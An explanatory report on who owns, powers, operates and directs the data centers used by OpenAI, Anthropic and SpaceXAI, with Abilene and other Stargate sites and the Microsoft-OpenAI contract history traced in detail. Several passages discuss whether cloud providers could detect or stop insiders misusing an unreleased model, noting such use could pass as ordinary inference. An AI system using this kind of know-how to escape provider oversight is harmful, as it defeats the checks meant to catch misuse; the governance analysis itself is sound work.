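# AI labs' own data centers: who controls Stargate, Colossus and Anthropic's sites, and who can see inside

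## What does it mean for an AI lab to control its own data center?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models, along with electrical and cooling equipment. The largest serve a handful of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. These labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Labs usually rented computing power on this scale from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google). Since 2024, these three labs have moved part of their computing to sites that they direct themselves, lease in full or own. Press coverage tends to call all of these the labs' "own" data centers, though the arrangements are quite different.

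The site at Abilene, Texas, for example, is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers, but OpenAI neither built it nor owns the chips inside. Crusoe (2025), a company that builds data centers, announced that it was developing the eight buildings in a joint venture with two investment firms. Oracle, the software and cloud company, owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile the research institute compiles from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The full chain of ownership is longer, but the developer, the chip owner and the user are already three different companies, and each could do something at Abilene that the others could not.

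### Five layers of control

Control of a data center has five layers: the land and building, the power, the chips, the daily operation of the machines, and the choice of workload, meaning which computing jobs the machines run. One company can control all five. When several companies share them, contracts determine what each may do to the others.

Whoever owns the land and building can evict the tenant, but how hard that is depends on the lease. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now also builds AI data centers, rents part of its Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York to Fluidstack, a "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips). According to the agreement attached to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), Somerset Operating Company owns about 621 acres, TeraWulf Brookings leases 43.5 of them, TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela subleases from Brookings, and Fluidstack rents from Akela. Google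 guarantees some of Fluidstack's obligations. Akela may not seek to end the lease until it has notified Google in writing, and Google may then fix the default itself. For missed rent, Google has 15 days to say it will pay and 30 days from a correct invoice to do so. If Fluidstack misses payments or becomes insolvent, Google can take over as tenant, and neither trigger depends on what the machines compute. In the first six years, Google can refuse to take over only if the installed equipment could draw less than half of the agreed power.

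Whoever supplies the power can switch the site off. The supplier may be the local utility, the owner of a generating plant on the site, or a landlord who provides electricity and cooling with the building. The Abilene site has both grid substations and its own gas turbines. Most large sites also have backup generators, so a cut in grid supply would not stop the machines immediately. A power cut is a crude way to influence a lab because it halts everything in the building, including the lab's service to paying customers.

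Financiers treat chips as a separate asset from the building that houses them. The rating agency KBRA notes in *AI Compute Financings* that data centers and computing equipment lose value on different timelines. The chips may belong to the lab, a cloud company, or a financing vehicle that exists only to hold them. *GPU Financing for Data Centers*, a chip lender's own explainer, describes loans in which the chips are the collateral. The borrower decides what they run, but if it defaults, the lender seizes and sells them. Increasingly, such finance is secured by a take-or-pay contract, under which a customer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Data Centres and AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026). Clifford Chance also lists as a risk that the chips may sit in somebody else's data center. A creditor would then need access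 to another company's building to repossess them. This is presumably one reason why another law firm, BCLP, advises lenders in *Keep the infra in AI infra* (2026) to secure rights to step in, replace the operator, and reach the software and data.

The operator is the company whose staff run the machines, the network and the cluster software day to day. They can log in, and they can also lock a customer out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies providing computing power can grant and revoke access to hardware, and that they track its performance and debug faults. The industry uses the word more loosely. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS contracts*, a law firm's account of renting chips as a service, uses "data center operators" for the companies that host and run the physical facilities. Crusoe was an operator in this physical sense at Abilene, where its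 role was to build and operate the campus, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Running a cluster of Oracle's chips inside the campus is a separate job, and the company that runs the facility may have no access to what the chips are doing.

The last layer of control is the choice of workload. A data center where one lab makes that choice is a self-directed site, whoever owns the building and the chips. Abilene is one. This layer is also the hardest for outsiders to trace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers use many of them remotely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, the institute sometimes cannot tell who uses it or what share they use, because the contracts are often secret.

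### From rented cloud to full ownership

Labs obtain computing power through four main arrangements, which differ in how many of the five layers the lab itself holds. A lab can use several at once. The table shows who typically holds each layer.

| Arrangement | Land and building | Power | Chips | Daily operation | Choice of workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company or utility | Cloud company | Cloud company | Lab, within the capacity it rents |
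| Dedicated cloud cluster | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company, landlord or utility | Cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Lab, for the whole cluster |
| Leased building | Landlord | Landlord or utility | Lab, or a firm that leases chips to it | Lab, or a contractor it hires | Lab |
| Full ownership | Lab | Utility, or the lab's own plant | Lab, subject to lenders' claims | Lab | Lab |

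A lab that uses the shared cloud is one customer among many. The hyperscaler supplies nearly all the physical infrastructure, including land, power, cooling, network connections and chips. Heim and colleagues explain that labs accept this because building a data center has a large up-front cost and big providers can run chips more cheaply. The two sides share responsibility for security. The provider guards the premises, keeps hardware up to date, isolates customers from one another and runs the firewalls, while the customer protects its own data and sets its employees' permissions.

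The hyperscaler also collects records in the course of providing the service. It knows who the customer is and which hardware they requested for how many hours, and it measures power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running well. Some providers also record how heavily each chip is used. According to Heim and colleagues, customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify the billing data, and could disguise the technical readings only by giving up some performance. Providers typically cannot inspect the code and data of a customer's job, by design.

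A dedicated cloud cluster is a block of machines, sometimes an entire campus, that a cloud company sets aside for one customer. One example is Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data center by power. The lab gains certainty about capacity and usually a say in the design. It may also get bare-metal access, renting whole physical machines and running its own software on them with little or none of the provider's software in between. This reduces the cloud company's role in daily operation but doesn't end it, because the company still owns the chips and controls who can reach them. Abilene roughly fits this arrangement, with Oracle as the cloud provider, but Oracle does not own the buildings.

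When a lab leases a data center building directly, it can do without a cloud company. In July 2026 Anthropic took a 20-year lease on about 401 MW of capacity for computing equipment at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. The contract is worth about $19 billion to TeraWulf, which owns the campus, and the first capacity is due in the second half of 2027. According to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, TeraWulf has to finance and build the campus, handle the electrical and mechanical systems, meet Anthropic's specifications and operate the infrastructure. The article doesn't list chips among these duties. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported a far larger deal of the same general type in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A landlord in this position has a contract and can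 meter the site's power, but doesn't need an account on the cluster. If the lab hires a neocloud to own and run the chips, however, that company has the same view of the machines as a hyperscaler would.

A lab with full ownership controls all the layers, or nearly all. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. The same list names Oracle as the owner of Abilene, though Oracle owns only the chips there, so the label doesn't always mean full ownership. OpenAI has also begun to speak of owning sites. In November 2026 it made promises about "the campuses we own and operate". Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes the phrase but doesn't list the campuses. Even a lab that owned the land, the building and every chip would usually still need power from the grid, and would probably still depend on its lenders.

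### Training, inference and the units of size

The chips in these buildops do two main kinds of work. In training, a model learns from a very large dataset, and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips working on one job. In inference, the finished model does tasks for people, such as answering questions or writing programs. Heim and colleagues add two lesser stages, the design experiments before training and the refinement of the model on smaller datasets afterwards. The same cluster can switch between all of these. A customer who has a given number of chips for a given number of hours can use that computation for one enormous training run, several small ones, or many simultaneous copies of an existing model.

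Data center sizes are given in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and the figures mislead unless the reader knows which equipment they cover. Epoch AI distinguishes the power drawn by the AI chips, by the servers that contain them, by all computing equipment including network switches (IT power), and by the entire facility, including lighting, cooling and electrical losses. It estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which it assumes is 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 elsewhere unless it has better evidence.

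Epoch AI estimates that each of the eight buildings at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of total power. The campus therefore has 824 MW of IT power and about 1,180 MW of total power, and the second figure is the "1.2 gigawatt" in Crusoe's announcement. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because machines stand idle or need maintenance. The 824 MW is only partly confirmed. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW, and Epoch AI counts the last two as running from November 1 based on how fast the earlier ones went up.

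Power alone does not show how much computing a site can do, since some chips do more per watt than others. For that, analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance. Epoch AI's formula is

H100-equivalents = total peak operations per second (in 8-bit arithmetic) ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

where the divisor is the peak speed of a single H100. Abilene's chips could reach about 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, which makes roughly 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is much lower. According to a press report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for the site, so each would count for about two and a half H100s. Rankings shift with the unit. New Carlisle leads Colossus 2 on IT power, by 1,037 MW to 946 MW, and trails it on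 computing, by 818,000 H100-equivalents to 1,112,000.

### Why it matters who holds each layer

Suppose a few people with privileged access to a lab's models and chips wanted to use a powerful unreleased model for their own ends. They would hardly need to train anything, but they would need a lot of computing power for inference, because it determines how many copies of the model can run and how fast. If the lab rents its chips, those copies run on another company's machines. That company can observe some of what happens on them and can withdraw the service, so the insiders need it either to cooperate or not to notice. If the lab holds every layer itself, the insiders no longer face that possible obstacle.

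Visibility is what an outside party can learn about a site's size, its user and its workload. Leverage is an outside party's practical ability to withhold, slow or end a lab's computing. Often one party has visibility and another has leverage. An analyst with satellite images has some visibility and no leverage, while a lender with a claim on the chips may have considerable leverage without knowing what the chips are running. A hyperscaler that rents out its own machines has some of both, which is why the labs' move away from hyperscalers might matter more than a change of supplier usually would. Later sections examine visibility and leverage separately, and then test the claim about insiders.

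Neither part was complete, even in the shared cloud. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computation a job used. But they could not tell which model was running, or on what data, without direct access to the customer's code. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is still untested whether providers could classify work that a customer deliberately disguised. Insiders might not need to disguise their private use, because on chips that already serve the lab's models all day it would look like somewhat more inference.

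Cloud providers can easily cut off a whole account, and routinely do, but Heim and colleagues found no way to cut off one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A hyperscaler that grew suspicious of a very large customer, often a strategic partner, would have to either shut down the customer's account or ask for an explanation from its management, who might be the source of the problem.

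Heim and colleagues wanted the law to require cloud providers to do what they already could: keep records on frontier developers, verify what those developers reported and refuse service to any that broke the rules. They were concerned with companies that evade their regulators, not with a faction that deceives or captures its own company. They foresaw that a developer might supply its own computing, and argued that it should not escape the rules by labelling its use "internal". Under such a rule, a lab that moved out of the cloud would still have to keep records, but its own employees would be keeping them.

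## Why did the labs look beyond the big cloud companies, and how far have they moved?

None of the three labs has moved out of the cloud entirely. SpaceXAI comes closest, since it does most of its computing at its Colossus sites, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have added very large sites outside the hyperscalers' clouds while promising the hyperscalers more money than before. OpenAI's path is the easiest to follow because Microsoft, its first big supplier, published a summary of the terms each time the two companies renegotiated.

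### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider as part of the deal. Microsoft's influence went beyond computing. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and he got his job back within days.

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity ended on January 21, 2025, the day President Trump announced Stargate. Microsoft (2025) replaced it with a right of first refusal, which gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI needed. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's building of additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models", so OpenAI evidently still needed its permission. OpenAI's API, through which outside developers use its models in their own software,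 stayed exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate, though Microsoft played down the change's importance. Research and training, the first work Microsoft allowed to leave its machines, matter most for the question of insiders because labs develop their unreleased models there.

Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, in which Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft both announced that Microsoft had given up the right of first refusal and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's API would stay exclusive to Azure until OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence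 (AGI) and an independent panel of experts confirmed it.

Under the October terms, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI said these methods included, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which the public might never see. The published terms give Microsoft a right to use such models but don't explain how it would find out that one existed.

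Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on April 27, 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025, including this one. OpenAI may now serve all its products, including the API, from any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" and has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's summary of the changes doesn't mention research methods or internal models, so outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its claim on those. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

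OpenAI's products must still reach Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* paraphrases this as "cannot—or chooses not to", which would give OpenAI an easier way out. The contract is not public, so the difference may just be loose drafting. The amendment's most immediate effect was to remove a legal risk to OpenAI's agreement with Amazon. No published term now lets Microsoft block or match OpenAI's deals with other suppliers.

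### Motives, stated and inferred

The best-supported reason is a shortage of computing capacity, which both suppliers and customers describe. Microsoft's executives said in October 2025 that they expected the cloud computing shortage to last beyond June 2026, according to the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley (2025). OpenAI turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle that year to meet heavy demand, Newsfilter reports. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it "significantly underestimated" how much computing it would need, which held back its products, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. It also says there that demand has consistently exceeded the computing available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has some reason to emphasize unmet demand when selling shares, but Microsoft had no such reason to publicize that it was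 turning customers away.

Some of Microsoft's shortage was a choice. Chief executive Satya Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that the company had turned down some business and felt better each time. He said Microsoft did not want a business for the long term if all the demand was "for just one meter", meaning one kind of billed service, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Renting AI chips in bulk to one enormous customer comes close to that description.

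Money was the other limit. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure by October 2025 and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion a year, which Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) describes as far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. OpenAI's accounts are consistent with this. On March 31, 2026, the company had no debt and had spent just $46 million on capital investment in the quarter, against about $665 billion of purchase commitments, according to figures from The Information cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Other companies were borrowing to put up the buildings and buy the chips. The hyperscalers' own funds are also stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet,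 Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft ran short partly because it would not pay for everything that OpenAI wanted, so the shortage is hard to separate from the financing.

Speed is a weaker explanation. The largest sites go from empty land to working machines in less than two years, according to Epoch AI, but hyperscalers can hire the same builders. In March 2026 Microsoft took on two buildings and a 900 MW power plant at Abilene, next to OpenAI's campus, after OpenAI had dropped plans to expand there. Crusoe is the developer for both companies, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*. Speed might explain why labs use specialist developers, but not why they would need to leave a hyperscaler to do so.

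Cost and custom design come up as reasons mostly in analysts' comments. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* includes two industry analysts' views on Anthropic's building plan with Fluidstack. Jack Gold thought the labs wanted control over costs, supply and customization. Sid Nag expected them to accept more risk at the start in return for cheaper computing later. There is little sign of savings so far. OpenAI's $46 million suggests it owns almost nothing, so it can hardly be saving through ownership. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus capacity, possibly at a large premium, according to Epoch AI, so it seems to care more about getting chips soon than about getting them cheaply.

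OpenAI argues that no single chip architecture can serve every need, and it lists Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras, Amazon's Trainium and its own chip with Broadcom. But it still does all of its training and most of its inference on Nvidia chips. A lab can also get specialized hardware without leaving the big cloud companies, since Amazon makes Trainium.

Bargaining power is a plausible motive. Microsoft has listed OpenAI among its competitors since 2024, and OpenAI gave Microsoft its own heading among the risks it described to investors, Newsfilter reports. Nag says the labs don't want to leave "their destiny to the hyperscalers". But Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts in early 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI is weighing heavily on Azure*. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*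 cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI also brought in more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June.

Gold also suggested that labs want to keep the development of their models confidential. This motive bears most directly on what insiders could hide, but it has the least evidence, a single analyst's remark. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions it in their summaries of the contract. Shortage and money are enough to explain most of what OpenAI did, but a hyperscaler would lose its view of the work whatever the motive.

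### OpenAI's supply contracts

OpenAI now buys computing from all three hyperscalers, from Oracle and from a growing number of smaller companies. The table lists the main contracts for cloud capacity and buildings. The amounts for Oracle and Amazon come from a tally by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, and the CoreWeave figure comes from BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test*. The most recent contract is with TensorWave, a neocloud. It will install AMD chips for OpenAI in several data centers, with the first due in the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

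| Supplier | Amount or size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 2025 | Tunguz |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier commitments | October 2025 | OpenAI |
| Amazon | $38 billion | 2025 | Tunguz |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | 2025 | BTW Media |
| Google | No public amount | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| SB Energy (SoftBank) | Lease of a 10 GW campus | August 2026 | Deutscher |
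| TensorWave | 457 MW for six years | November 2026 | ServerNews |

Tunguz's tally of OpenAI's commitments comes to $1.15 trillion, excluding a further agreement that OpenAI signed with Amazon in February 2026. Of that total, $540 billion is for chips from Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, and $610 billion is for cloud companies. Microsoft and Amazon account for $288 billion of the cloud spending, or about 47 percent. Microsoft had an exclusive claim on OpenAI's cloud business before 2025, so the hyperscalers' share of OpenAI's planned cloud spending has fallen to roughly half, although the amount OpenAI has promised them has grown greatly. Their share is 25 percent if the chip deals are included. The nearest figure for Anthropic is 31 percent of more than $900 billion, owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint.

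These totals are uncertain. PitchBook's *OpenAI the IPO that cannot afford to wait* (2026) treats the whole $1.15 trillion as multiyear commitments that "do not flex downward". But the financial statements reviewed by The Information showed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of it for computing. The gap of nearly $500 billion suggests that much of what the companies announced was not yet binding or depended on conditions. The timing is just as uncertain. Tunguz's schedule, based on his own assumptions, has OpenAI paying these suppliers $14 billion in 2026, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year.

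Payments to Microsoft are a better measure of how far OpenAI has moved than announcements are. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September 30, 2026, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue, after $24.1 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft doesn't separate cloud fees from its share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20 percent, but the split can be roughly estimated. PitchBook put OpenAI's revenue at about $2 billion a month in the spring. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the business grew 70 percent in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Quarterly revenue would then be about $10 billion and Microsoft's share about $2 billion,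 leaving roughly $8 billion for cloud services. The estimate could easily be off by a billion or two, but Microsoft was clearly still one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing more than a year and a half after its exclusivity ended.

### How much of the computing has moved?

OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rented had a combined power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. O'Brien reported that Crusoe had completed only two of the eight buildings at Abilene by late March 2026. At 147 MW each, those two could have supplied at most about 15 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The share should be larger now. Some forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and the full Abilene campus would be about a fifth to a quarter of that.

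Neither figure counts the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its own Azure customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's computing, and at most 50 percent. OpenAI receives some of the revenue from these copies but has no operational control over the machines.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody outside the industry knows how long chips wait between sale and installation. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if the wait is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. They cover what the labs use, wherever the machines are, so they don't show how much of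 it has left the hyperscalers' clouds.

The labs' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 percent and kept growing that much faster than the total. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, because the growth would have to be funded.

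Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the IT power of the largest AI data center had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Its computing capacity had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, because each new generation of chips does more with the same electricity. The hyperscalers have kept pace, and Amazon owns New Carlisle, currently the largest site by IT power.

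## Who owns and runs OpenAI's Stargate sites?

President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company backed by OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Fortune (2025) described it as a "newly formed joint venture" that was investing $100 billion and would eventually invest up to $500 billion. There is no sign that this company ever owned a site. The sites' owners are Oracle, SoftBank and several developers, and an OpenAI affiliate has owned land in Georgia since July 2026.

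### How a company became a brand

By September 2025 the partners were calling Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" in a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025). They put its planned capacity at nearly 7 GW, including OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave, which was not among the backers in January. In April 2026, OpenAI described Stargate as its own "long-term effort" and said that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve" (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). By then the name covered most of what OpenAI was building with partners outside Microsoft's cloud.

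The fullest account of what happened in between comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. After the announcement, OpenAI employees toured the country looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW. Executives discussed making Stargate a separate company that would build data centers and lease them back to OpenAI, while some wanted to use it only to raise money. Neither plan went ahead. OpenAI found that it would pay significantly more to borrow on its own, and lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Oracle therefore took on sites, and OpenAI became its customer.

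This account is secondhand and relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what is known about the sites. No Stargate company appears among the developers, landlords and chip owners that Epoch AI lists. The flagship site at Abilene is also older than the joint venture and took the Stargate name later. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing the land in May 2024. Crusoe, the developer, applied for a permit for the site's power plant five months before Trump's announcement.

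The totals are harder to interpret now that Stargate is a brand. OpenAI had promised to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and in April 2026 it said it had already done so, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with a little over 9 GW planned in total, and only Abilene was running. Both counts can be right, because OpenAI was counting capacity it had secured rather than capacity that existed. It may also have included rented capacity at other sites.

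### Abilene, layer by layer

At least three companies besides OpenAI are involved in the land and buildings at Abilene. The eight buildings stand on the campus of Lancium, an energy and land developer, according to the data center directory Baxtel. Crusoe built them and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, so OpenAI is not Crusoe's tenant. If Oracle stopped paying rent, Crusoe would have a claim against Oracle, and OpenAI would have to rely on whatever Oracle had promised it. The joint venture through which Crusoe developed the buildings presumably also has lenders with their own claim on the property.

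Electricity comes mainly from the regional grid, which includes power from nearby wind farms. Crusoe added a gas plant on the site. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe applied to build 360 MW of generation, got its permit six days later and ordered ten turbines in December 2024. Oracle has described the plant as a backup, but Altman said on a visit in 2025, "We’re burning gas to run this data center", according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). At full output the plant would cover about 30 percent of the roughly 1,180 MW that the campus can draw, so it could not keep the whole campus running if the grid connection failed.

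Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the campus at $31.2 billion. The first building was running by late September 2025 and the second by late December. Epoch AI puts the start of the next two in May 2026 and the last four between September and November, which would bring the campus to its full 824 MW of IT power.

These dates are less certain than they look. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, the equivalent of only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the other two to late May. Satellite images had shown the exteriors of the third and fourth buildings finished in March. An analyst can see cooling equipment on a roof and cars in a parking lot, but not whether the machines inside are working.

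Two companies share the daily operation. Crusoe's role covers the physical campus, while the computing, in OpenAI's words, "operates on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure".

OpenAI chooses what runs at Abilene, and it has used the site for the most sensitive work a lab does, training a frontier model. It trained GPT-5.5 there, which it described in April 2026 as its smartest model yet. It also serves models to users from the site, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026). OpenAI has moved some of its frontier training from Microsoft's machines to Oracle's, so insiders who wanted to misuse an unreleased model at Abilene would still be using Oracle's chips, in Oracle's cloud.

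OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW, according to Epoch AI, but said in March 2026 that it had dropped the idea. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He did not say why those locations were better. Microsoft's two buildings will bring the combined complex to ten buildings and 2.1 GW, according to WTOP News.

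OpenAI held neither the land nor the lease at Abilene, so it could turn down the extra buildings without having to sell anything, but it also had no obvious way to choose who took them instead. Crusoe found another customer, Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's exclusive computing provider until 14 months earlier.

### The other sites

Most of the other US sites follow the Abilene model, in which a specialist developer develops the site and OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. The table shows the announced arrangements, and OpenAI is the intended user of every site. The first six rows come from Epoch AI and describe progress in April 2026. Their capacities are total facility power, including cooling and losses. The last two rows cover the campuses OpenAI announced in summer 2026.

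| Site | Developer or landlord | Chip owner | Operator | Planned capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | Probably Oracle, for the machines | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto the first building; handover due late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Probably Oracle, for the machines | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | Probably Oracle, for the machines | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
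| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Probably Oracle, for the machines | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | SB Energy, for the buildings | 1.2 GW | First building framed; delivery due October 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | Unclear | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Unclear | SB Energy, for the buildings | About 8 GW of IT power | First 800 MW due in 2028 |
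| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI affiliate | Undecided | Undecided | 3.2 GW | County approved the site plan in November 2026 |

Oracle would own the chips at Abilene and at four of the six other sites in Epoch AI's April list. Those five sites account for about 8.1 GW of the 9.6 GW planned. For most of Stargate's planned capacity, OpenAI would be switching from one very large cloud supplier to another.

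Epoch AI's attribution of the chips relies on announcements from 2025, so it may be out of date for sites where no chips have arrived. Oracle may also not be the only source of money for the chips. When the partners announced the Shackelford and New Mexico sites and a third in the Midwest, the New York Times reported that Oracle would finance all three and oversee construction. Oracle hoped to cover part of the cost through "new kinds of financial deals with various partners", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Partners in those deals could end up owning some of the chips. The Midwest site was apparently Port Washington, which Katti described as a project with Oracle.

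OpenAI takes on some of the risks that an owner would normally bear. Its agreement with Oracle covers 4.5 GW of capacity, and Converge Digest put its value at more than $300 billion over five years. The Information reported that the two companies share the economic risk of cost overruns and savings. If that is accurate, OpenAI loses money when an Oracle building goes over budget, even though it owns neither the building nor the chips inside.

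Power supply varies more between sites than chip ownership does. At Shackelford and in New Mexico, developers plan to generate electricity from natural gas on site, partly to avoid long waits for a grid connection. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power. DTE could therefore cut off the Michigan campus, but utilities would have much less influence over the Texas and New Mexico sites.

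Lordstown still counts as one of Stargate's seven sites, but it is now mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, which SoftBank runs with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn. SoftBank bought the former General Motors plant there for $375 million, and according to Baxtel it was meant to host a key Stargate data center. Satellite images from February showed no large data center under construction, and Lordstown has since banned future data centers. Stargate's seven sites therefore include plans that may come to little as well as working campuses.

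OpenAI has also given the Stargate name to projects abroad, including one in Abu Dhabi. The table leaves them out because it is harder to establish who will own and operate them.

### SB Energy becomes OpenAI's landlord

OpenAI had hoped that its Milam County site would be the first data center it built for itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it outright. In September and October 2025, OpenAI's team traveled to Japan several times to negotiate with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son. In January 2026 they announced a compromise. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops data centers and power plants, and OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate the campus. SoftBank's side owns the project and OpenAI controls the design, according to Tom's Hardware.

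The design covers the layout of the cluster, the racks, the cooling and the power equipment. OpenAI decides how many chips work together as a unit and how they connect, which largely determines whether a cluster suits one huge training run or many smaller jobs. This is more influence than a tenant usually has. But control over the design does not by itself give a company the right to run the machines, nor does it protect the company if the owner shuts the building down.

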